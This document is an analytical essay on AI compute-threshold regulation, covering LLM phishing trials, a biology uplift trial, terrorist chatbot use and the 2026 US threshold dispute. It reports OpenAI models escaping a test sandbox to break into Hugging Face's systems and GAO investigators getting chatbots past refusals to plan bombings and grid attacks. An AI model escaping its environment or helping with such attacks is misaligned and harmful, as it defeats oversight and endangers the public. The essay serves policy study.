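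*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, a 2026 trial by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, tested automatically tailored emails on about 7,700 people and found that tailoring almost tripled the click rate compared with generic phishing. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the trial, gives a factor of 2.4 instead. According to the security company Phishing Tackle, the emails went to real inboxes as part of a university's own phishing-awareness programme and cost about three cents each. Both figures are below the factor of 4.5 in the 2024 trial, but they come from a far larger group under more realistic conditions.

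How much the attacker knows about a target also matters. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, had GPT-4o write simulated messages for 180 American workers, using four levels of information about their jobs. The odds that a worker would choose to click rose by 28% with each added level, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. The workers were stating their intentions in a survey and knew the messages were fake. About a third of the comments on personal details were negative, usually because a detail did not fit the person's real work. The model was the same throughout, so the improvement came from better information, not more training compute.

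### Larger and smaller models on the same task

None of these trials was designed to compare models of different sizes. Meta made that comparison in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) had five models attempt spearphishing in 250 simulated conversations each. A language model played the victims, and a model also judged how well each attempt went.

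The judge rated OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo highest, closely followed by Alibaba's Qwen2-72B. Llama 3 70B came next, then the much larger Llama 3 405B, and finally Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on the Llama 3 models, reports that the 70B model succeeded in 24% of attempts and the 405B model in 14%.

Among the models with known totals, this order is the reverse of what training compute would predict. Llama 3 405B took about six times as much compute to train as the 70B version. Qwen2-72B learned from about 7 trillion tokens, so its total was

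C ≈ 6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (7 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP,

about a thirteenth of the largest Llama's. A threshold of 10^25 would have selected Llama 3 405B for testing and passed over two models that did better on this task.

A simulated victim may not react like a person, though. Llama 3 70B also played the victims and judged the two Llama models, and it may have responded better to text in its own style. As a check, four people graded ten conversations per model without knowing which model had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave GPT-4 Turbo 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. Their scores agreed well with the judge's overall, but ten conversations are too few to show whether the smaller Llama was better. The safest reading is that Llama 3 405B did not visibly outperform Llama 3 70B, despite using six times as much training compute.

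### The hardware a campaign needs

If small models are good enough for spearphishing, an attacker does not need a data centre. Puri, a researcher at the policy research organisation RAND, tried to measure how small the models and hardware could be.

The first part of the study uses scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Puri averaged each model's results on six tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. For each date, he took the models that had passed a given average and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For an average of 35%, a middling score given that the best model averaged 52%, that size shrank about tenfold in a year. The year probably ended around May 2025, when Puri consulted most of the online sources in his reference list.

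A tenfold fall in model size does not mean a tenfold fall in training compute, because developers often train small models on more data, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B. The result also depends on which models people upload. Thousands of slightly altered copies of small models would lower the figure even if nobody had found a better way to train one. Some developers also train their models specifically to score well on the tests, as Puri acknowledges.

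The second part estimates the hardware needed for four campaigns modelled on real cases: a spearphishing fraud, a network of fake accounts, scams with cloned voices, and mass production of fake nude images. The spearphishing case is a 2015 fraud that cost the American company Ubiquiti more than $46 million. Puri assumed that an attacker who already controlled the necessary email accounts would send about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees over two weeks or more.

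Because many details of such campaigns are uncertain, Puri ran simulations across a range of values. For spearphishing, these were 2,500 to 25,000 emails of 100 to 500 tokens, written by models with 2 to 30 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, the largest version of the campaign needs about

25,000 × 500 × 2 × (3 × 10^10) ≈ 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP.

One of Nvidia's A100 chips could do that much arithmetic in 40 minutes at full speed, although chips run well below full speed when writing text. The EU's threshold for training is about 13 million times higher. Puri raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for extra work, such as researching the targets. Even then, ten V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, would be enough for any of the four campaigns. Puri puts their second-hand price at a few thousand dollars.

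In Heiding and colleagues' model, an attacker must send thousands of emails to recover the cost of building the system. But their middle estimate of the break-even point, about 10,000 emails, is well within the range that Puri simulated, so computing power would not stop an attacker from breaking even.

### Whether a lower limit could separate harmful use

Puri argues that lowering the limits on compute to cover such campaigns would not work, because it would also stop ordinary business and academic work, which needs more compute than the campaigns do.

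The study's figures support a weaker version of this claim. The table compares the study's estimates for five ordinary tasks with the range for spearphishing, calculated as above and without the tenfold margins.

| Task | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Checking a day's email for 1,000 employees | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| **Spearphishing campaign** | **10^15 to 7.5 × 10^17** |
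| Recognising objects during four hours of driving | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Predicting the structure of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Training a recommendation system | 10^18 to 10^19 |

The two smallest tasks need less compute than the spearphishing campaign, which contradicts the claim that every ordinary task needs more. The figure for one of them, checking email, is too low because Puri multiplies 1,000 employees by 100 emails and 100 tokens and gets 800,000 tokens instead of 10 million. The correct figure is about 10^16 operations, which is within the range for spearphishing. The conclusion that a simple limit would fail still holds, because a limit low enough to stop even the largest version of the campaign would also block the protein research and the recommendation system.

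But this argument concerns limits on running models, such as export controls on chips or caps on the computing power a customer can rent. Lowering a training threshold would require more developers to test and report, but it would not take computing power away from a call centre or a laboratory.

Puri's figures say something about training thresholds only through the size of the models. At 30 billion parameters, a dense model would reach the EU threshold after

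D = 10^25 / (6 × 3 × 10^10) ≈ 5.6 × 10^13 tokens,

or 56 trillion. Even with 36 trillion tokens, the largest training set among the European Commission's examples, its total would be about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Almost any model in Puri's range is therefore below the EU threshold and far below the American one.

The argument also requires that models of this size are good enough to carry out the campaigns, which Puri concedes is not fully proven. The supporting evidence includes experiments in which small models were about as persuasive on political issues as much larger ones. It also includes a public ranking of chatbots, on which several open-weight models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have overtaken Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that wrote the emails in the 2024 trial. That ranking reflects which answers people prefer in a chat, not how many recipients would click on an email.

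*GuardPhish* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It tested eight open-weight models offline, and one of them, Mistral Small (24 billion parameters), produced a usable phishing email for 85.5% of the requests. The study did not send the emails to anyone, so it shows that the model would comply and write a complete email, but not that people would believe it. To test that, someone would still need to repeat the 2024 trial with a small model doing both the research and the writing. The research may be harder for a small model, since it takes several steps and an early mistake about the target spoils the email.

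General progress makes a good result likely. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Ho and colleagues roughly estimated, matching GPT-4o two and a half years after its release would take about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is enough to train a model with 30 billion parameters on about 13.5 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount by current standards. A model in Puri's range could plausibly do what the models in the trial did by late 2026, or sooner with distillation.

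To cover such models and allow for further progress, a training threshold would have to be below 10^24 FLOP, and perhaps much lower. Microsoft's Phi-2, one of the two language models Puri used to measure the cost of writing text, took only about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train. A threshold that low would require developers of many harmless models to run tests, and it is unclear what those tests should look for. Heiding and colleagues point out that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. A test of whether a model can write a believable work email would flag nearly every useful model.

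Recipients can also use models to detect phishing. In the same 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails as suspicious and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in six, which would be far too high for a working inbox.

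## Terrorism: biological weapons trials, specialised models and attacks with conventional explosives

A language model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon able to kill thousands of people, which very few terrorist groups have attempted. It could also help with a home-made bomb or a shooting, which attackers have long managed without AI. The laws in California and New York cover help with mass-casualty weapons but not advice on building an ordinary bomb. Researchers have studied the biological risk through written tests and one large laboratory trial. Police have real cases of models being used in ordinary attacks, but nobody has measured how much the models contributed.

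### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners in a biology laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. In the summer of 2025 they spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, working alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Staff taught the participants laboratory safety but not how to do the tasks.

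The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, which normally detect and block dangerous requests, so these filters could not block answers the models could otherwise give. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

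The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three central tasks. Four people in the model group and five in the internet group did so.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Three central tasks, rate assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Three central tasks, forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Three central tasks, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
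| Growing cells, one of the three tasks, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models did not help significantly with the main outcome, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). About 75 people per group would have been enough at the success rates assumed in planning, but at the rate seen in the internet group, detecting a doubling of that rate with the same reliability would take roughly 350 per group. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

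An analysis that was not planned beforehand pooled the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model. It estimates that a person with access to AI models is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62). The estimated probability of any benefit is about 86%. For the three central tasks, the estimated ratio is 1.32 (interval from 0.69 to 2.35).

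These intervals include both no benefit and a more than twofold one, so the trial neither shows uplift nor rules it out, though it is evidence against a very large effect. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, an effect at the top of the last interval would raise that to about 15%. How alarming such a rise would be depends on how many people try and what other obstacles they face. The trial left out several that a terrorist would face, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project.

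Some other results suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people in the model group than in the internet group reached the step, and the model group grew cells successfully about six days earlier. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group grew cells successfully, compared with 63% of the internet group, a significant difference. But that comparison excludes 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and those who stayed in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

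### Why models do better on written tests

The trial's results were surprising partly because models had done so well on written tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to carry out laboratory methods and what to do when experiments go wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model called Beam, gives the experts' score on the questions that need no images as 21.1%, so the test is hard even for specialists.

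*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. Over that period, the best score on the text-only questions rose more than fourfold, and OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as expert virologists. But in the laboratory trial, novices who could use o3 throughout completed the work no more often than people without it.

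Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the tests use expert questions in technical language. An expert who puts such a question to a model can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a novice may not notice the error. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. The model group submitted its first requests for supplies sooner than the internet group, but was about as likely to request the right supplies. The second explanation is that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

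The other explanation is that participants did not know how to use the models well. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. A determined attacker might practise for much longer. But participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have been enough. The model group's belief that the models were helping fell between weeks two and eight, while people without access became more convinced that models would have helped them.

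Neither study shows how training compute affects this kind of help. The best scores in Justen's study rose while developers were both increasing compute and improving post-training, so the rise does not show how much each contributed. In the laboratory study, participants switched freely between models of different sizes. To measure the effect of scale, researchers would have to assign different models to different groups, and they would need far more participants because completion rates were so low.

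The trial is also dated. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst the newest models could do, and note that newer assistants built for biology make fewer errors. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so judgements about them rest on written tests and exercises with experts.

### Anthropic's precautionary decisions

AI companies have to decide on safeguards before such evidence arrives. In May 2025, a month before the laboratory trial began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than its earlier models. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) explains that the company could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons. Participants in the trial then used Opus 4 with its classifiers off. The trial couldn't rule out such help either, so its result is consistent with Anthropic's decision.

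Anthropic now adds safeguards when a model reaches either of two capability thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. Anthropic (2026) reports that it treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but concludes that the model has not reached CB-2.

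The decision on CB-1 is a precaution. Anthropic reasons that Opus 5.5 is about as capable as earlier models that it had cautiously placed in the same category. In its summary for Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold. The decision therefore shows that Anthropic takes the risk seriously enough to pay for safeguards, but not how much uplift the model provides.

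The CB-2 decision rests on weaknesses that experts found when they tried to use Opus 5.5 for such work. The model struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise failed to notice. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence behind the similar decision on Mythos 5.1, found that most of it depended on exercises with human testers. Such exercises are closer to real use than a written test, but outsiders cannot easily repeat them, and different testers might get more out of the same model.

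Anthropic also treats small models as having reached CB-1, which makes its decisions relevant to compute. Claude Haiku 5.5, its small and fast model of October 2026, roughly matched or beat the larger Claude Sonnet 5 on four automated tests related to this threshold, but scored below Claude Opus 5. It beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on part of another test, which asked for predictions about genetic sequences. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5, on the grounds that it was not among the most capable models, so there is less evidence on it than on Opus 5.5.

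Anthropic has not published the training compute for Haiku 5.5, but most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and this small model very probably did too. If so, the American threshold does not cover a model that Anthropic itself treats as able to help a beginner make a known weapon. Anthropic added safeguards under its own policy, but California's law would not require a less careful developer with a similar model to do the same.

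The release order of these models is more favourable to compute thresholds. Anthropic first raised the concern about a large model, Opus 4, and extended similar precautions to Haiku 5.5 about 17 months later. As with cyberattacks, a filter that selected only the largest models might have given early warning of what small ones would later do. But Anthropic has not published Opus 4's total training compute, so nobody outside the company can say which legal thresholds it would have crossed.

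### Models trained on biological sequences

Some AI models that matter for biological weapons learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use them to predict how a protein folds or to propose new sequences. They have many medical uses, but a skilled person might misuse them to design something harmful.

Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data" (quoted in Heim and Koessler). It covered those trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold of 10^26. By July 2024, outside researchers had estimated that one biological model exceeded the lower threshold.

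Two thresholds were necessary because how much compute counts as large depends on the type of data. A chatbot trained with 10^23 FLOP would be weak by any recent standard, but in 2024 that was enough to place a biology model among the largest of its kind. Scaling laws also come mostly from work on text, so regulators can learn little from them about what a DNA model of a given size will be able to do.

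Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in February 2025, shows how far such models can exceed the lower threshold. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion tokens, each of them a single letter of DNA. By the usual approximation, its training compute was

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is about 22 times the order's biological threshold, but less than a quarter of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a forty-fifth of the general American one. President Trump revoked the order a month before Evo 2 was released, and neither California nor New York has a separate threshold for biological models, so the thresholds in force in 2026 do not single out Evo 2. It probably also falls outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models, because it generates DNA sequences rather than language, images or video.

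A lower threshold still misses useful models. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) gives the example of RoseTTAFold, a widely used open-source model that predicts protein structures. Training it took at most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/270 of the order's biological threshold, and would have cost about $10,000 at the time. The paper concludes that controlling computing power is impractical for many such tools. A threshold low enough to include them would apply to ordinary university research groups, which could pay for such a training run from a small grant.

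The word "primarily" creates another gap. Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and uses 1% of that compute on biological sequences. That 1% is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, five times the order's lower threshold. But most of the model's data is text, so only the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP would apply, and the model is below it.

The choice of data can also matter more than the amount of compute. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data as a safety measure. A model trained with the same compute on different DNA might be much more useful for harmful work, but it would fall on the same side of a compute threshold as Evo 2.

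A model like Evo 2 would probably not do much, though, for a terrorist without laboratory skill. It produces sequences, and its user must know what to ask for, judge whether the result is any good, and then make and test it. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, about 94% of novices failed to complete the three central tasks even though the researchers supplied the sequences. The people most likely to benefit are trained scientists, perhaps working for a state or a well-funded group, who already have a laboratory and want something that does not exist yet.

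This could change if chatbots learn to operate specialised models well for a beginner. The beginner would describe a goal in plain language, and the chatbot would choose the tool and interpret the output. Regulators would then need to know what the two models can do together, which they could not infer from either model's training compute. The beginner would still have to do the practical work and could not easily tell when the chatbot was wrong.

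### Two attacks with conventional explosives

On 1 January 2025 a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Fortune (2025) reported that the driver, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people and barely damaged the hotel. Police said a week later that he had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. According to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, he had asked it about explosives, buying fireworks and getting a phone without identifying himself. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called this use of AI a "game changer". He knew of no earlier case in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build a device, according to Police1.

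The public record does not show how much ChatGPT helped. TRT World's *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast* (2025) notes that officials did not disclose ChatGPT's answers about explosives or firearms. In a statement reproduced by techyes, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activity. Tom's Hardware reported that some of the answers were crucial to the planning. Readers cannot decide between these accounts without seeing the answers, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in playing down its product's role.

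Livelsberger was also a poor example of a novice, since he was a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces with years of military training. We can also learn little from the small amount of damage. McMahill thought that Livelsberger had probably planned something worse and that the steel-sided vehicle absorbed much of the force, while Livelsberger wrote that he did not mean to kill anyone else.

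The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 was far more destructive. Guy Bartkus killed himself, injured several other people and destroyed the clinic's building. According to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, records from an unnamed AI chat application show that Bartkus had researched how to make powerful explosions about four months before the attack.

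The same document attributes a much larger role to Daniel Park. It alleges that Park, who shared Bartkus's extremist views, sent him large quantities of chemicals for explosives. Three days after the chatbot session, Park allegedly came to stay for two weeks, and the two men experimented in a garage. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) adds that, according to the criminal complaint, Park had been buying the main chemical online since October 2022, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. If these allegations are true, Bartkus obtained materials and a partner for his experiments without a chatbot's help.

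### Whether a chatbot adds anything to a search engine

Both men could have used a search engine to find much of what they reportedly asked a chatbot. To measure uplift, researchers would have to compare people who plan with a chatbot against similar people who plan with a search engine, as Hong and colleagues did for laboratory work. The two criminal cases show that attackers use chatbots, but they don't provide that comparison, so they can't show that an attack would have failed or done less harm without a chatbot.

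A chatbot could still make planning easier than a search engine would. It gathers scattered information into one answer, adapts it to the user's situation and answers follow-up questions, which could save time and help someone who does not know what to search for. It can also give a confident wrong answer or a warning, and it leaves a record that police can obtain. Neither case shows which of these effects mattered.

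More cases have come to light since. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, counts at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It also cites research from Cambridge University in which militants from Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, said they often used chatbots and that doing so improved their operations. The militants' accounts are stronger evidence than the two American cases because the users themselves describe a benefit, but they may exaggerate, and no one has compared their attacks with and without chatbots. So many people now use chatbots for everyday questions that some of the eleven plots would involve them even if the answers made no difference.

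The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a more direct test in spring 2026. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Every chatbot refused at first but eventually complied, according to Actualno's Bulgarian news report *Федерални агенти на САЩ са получили помощ от водещите AI чатботове*. Two helped plan a bombing and two helped plan an attack on the electrical grid, each in under 12 hours. The GAO did not say which chatbot produced which plan.

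Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that a bomb squad commander thought the bomb described would work, and that the plans to attack the grid contained some errors. Kevin Walsh, who directs the GAO's audits of technology and cybersecurity, sees speed as the main danger, since the chatbots did in hours what would normally take weeks or months. He also pointed out that a chatbot cannot go to the shop for an attacker.

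The news reports mention no second team that did the same planning with a search engine, so the time saved is only an estimate. The GAO's investigators also did not go beyond planning. In the laboratory trial, the group using the model got further through the early steps but did not finish more often. A would-be bomber might likewise plan faster and still fail at the practical work. But making a simple bomb takes less skill than making a virus, so a good plan may be more useful to a bomber.

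A compute threshold would do little to prevent this kind of help. Investigators have not said which version of ChatGPT Livelsberger used, or which chatbot Bartkus used. If OpenAI is right that the answers were already public, a much smaller model could probably have given similar ones, because a model can learn facts that appear on many web pages without a very large training run. The GAO tested models from four of the largest AI companies, whose leading models are very probably above the EU's threshold already. Its investigators got past the developers' safeguards in every case.

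## The 2026 dispute over the US line: 10^26 or 10^25

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, announced that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If he is right, the laws in California and New York do not cover those models. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his reasoning. He thinks that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the algorithm research, even if training runs grow little. He concludes that a threshold of 10^26 on its own can miss capable models, and Anthropic wants 10^25 instead.

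### What Anthropic disclosed

McCandlish wrote that the models below 10^26 included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". But he did not name them, and Anthropic has not published a compute total for any model or fully explained how it counts compute. No outside body has checked the claim. Anthropic also sells models in several sizes, so "most" could be true even if all its largest models were above the threshold.

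*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the online forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish later confirmed that the totals include post-training. If so, uncounted reinforcement learning cannot explain the low figures. The figures could still be low because Anthropic leaves out other compute, such as what it spends on generating synthetic data or on training larger models whose outputs then teach smaller ones.

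Replying to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov said he thinks the disclosure is consistent with totals above 10^26 for the Mythos and Fable models, and probably for Opus 5.5. He puts Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5, below the threshold. Such guesses are uncertain, and he had earlier put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26. He had worked backwards from prices and hardware, assuming that Anthropic trained with 8-bit numbers. Most chips do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a wrong assumption about the format can double an estimate.

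The list of record-setting models on the Epoch Capabilities Index gives some reason to read McCandlish's phrase about the frontier cautiously. The only Claude model on the list from the first half of 2026 is Fable 5, released on 9 June, and OpenAI set the other records in those months. If Nesov is right that Fable 5 is above 10^26, the models below the threshold must have pushed the frontier on some other measure, such as programming or cyber skill. The claim could still be true, but it would mean less than it first seems to.

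backslashN called the disclosure very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Nesov was less worried. He supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the methods developed since then are three times as efficient. A developer would then still need

C ≈ (3 × 10^26) / 3 = 10^26 FLOP

to train an equally capable model. On these assumptions, the strongest abilities of mid-2026 have only just come down to the American threshold, though many slightly weaker models are already below it.

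### The Hugging Face breach and California's report

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the rules did not cover the incident because they relied only on the 10^26 threshold.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two other reasons why SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach. The law requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt. The law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Either reason would exempt the breach from reporting, regardless of the models' training compute.

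McCandlish could still be right that the threshold was another obstacle to reporting. SB 53 requires reports only about models above 10^26. KQED names GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model among those involved, and OpenAI has not published the training compute of either. If both were below 10^26, the law would not have applied to them even if the breach had injured someone. But lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have made the breach reportable unless California had also changed its definition of a reportable incident.

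A state report proposes to do that. Newsom released it on 18 November 2026, after cyberattacks by AI agents on companies and governments. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a state agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts. The report recommends state safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and power for the state to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

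Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further recommendations. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident, report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. The state would learn something from that compute figure about the faster research McCandlish describes, which a finished model's compute total does not show.

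Neither the Governor of California's announcement nor the radio station's list includes a new compute threshold. The governor refers to standards for "all AI companies", while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes duties for major developers of advanced models. If the legislature kept the present threshold, broader incident reporting would still miss a breach by a model below 10^26.

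The recommendations are not binding, and lawmakers would have to turn them into a bill. Meanwhile, the California Department of Technology has a form for public comments on SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department can recommend a different threshold after its yearly review, but only the legislature can change the law.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

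When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 the company has proposed covering large developers' models from 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic also drafted a federal bill and circulated it in Congress. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a company spokesperson told Politico that the bill followed the framework Anthropic had promoted since June.

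Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine leading companies and their models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to report it. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge that the danger was foreseeable, imminent and capable of causing harm on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

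Compute would again work as a filter, because crossing 10^25 would lead to an evaluation and the government could block a model only on evidence of danger. The lower threshold would therefore be only as useful as these evaluations, which critics of the draft think would be weak. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they examine. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. If he is right, the bill would require tests of more models than California's law covers, but the tests might reveal little about each one.

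The draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Depending on the final wording, developers could face a lower federal threshold but be freed from duties they now have under SB 53. After several days of criticism, Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### Sacks's objection and the limit to large developers

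David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the threshold the day after the leak. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he argued that small companies would find the costs harder to bear than large ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), which contrasts the proposed threshold with about 10^27 FLOP for leading models.

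The figure of 10^27 may be right for the largest training runs, but it describes the frontier as a whole poorly if McCandlish's disclosure is accurate. A threshold of 10^25 is 1% of a 10^27 run, but more than 10% of the compute for any Claude model trained with less than 10^26. GLM-5.2 also weakens Sacks's argument. It probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to pre-train, but was only a few months behind the best closed models on narrow cyber tasks. A developer who uses 10^25 FLOP well in 2026 can therefore get quite close to the frontier, at least in some skills.

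His point about startups is stronger, because 10^25 FLOP is no longer very expensive. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 7 million hours for a training run that size. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the final run would cost about $14 million, not counting staff, data or failed experiments. A well-funded startup can already afford this. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, the same run will cost about $7 million in 2029.

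"Most of Silicon Valley" is still an exaggeration, since most startups use other companies' models or adapt open-weight ones. Whether the final law would cover them depends on how it treats adaptation. If it counted the original developer's compute toward a startup's total, fine-tuning a large open-weight model could put the startup above the threshold even if the project were small. The European Commission's guidelines largely avoid this problem because a company that modifies a model normally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

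Anthropic answers the startup objection by saying that its proposal covers only large developers. The evidence for this limit is McCandlish's description, and IT之家, which reported it, does not say how Anthropic would define "large". TechSpot's summary of the leaked bill covers the evaluators and the conditions for blocking a model but mentions no size test, though a short news summary could easily omit one. Without a definition, nobody can tell how many startups the limit would protect, or whether a growing company would lose that protection after its first successful product.

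Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic went public in November 2026, as Zvi notes in *AI #195*, and would benefit if investors believed that it trains models more efficiently than its rivals. It also competes with smaller companies that offer cheaper models, and rules with high fixed costs would hurt those companies more than Anthropic. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in technology startups, so he has reason to oppose rules that raise their costs.

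McCandlish argues that the proposal would affect Anthropic more than most developers, because its efficient methods put more of its models between 10^25 and 10^26, but he concedes that he does not know other companies' compute totals. The proposal may add little extra work for Anthropic, since it already tests small models such as Haiku 5.5 and publishes the results. Disclosing even a rough compute figure does weaken Anthropic's competitive position, as he acknowledges, which makes the statement a little more credible than ordinary marketing.

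### How many models each threshold covers

Most leading developers keep their training compute secret, so nobody outside the companies can give an exact count of the models above either line in December 2026. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were above 10^25 FLOP. Far fewer were above 10^26 FLOP, with outside estimates placing GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 in that group.

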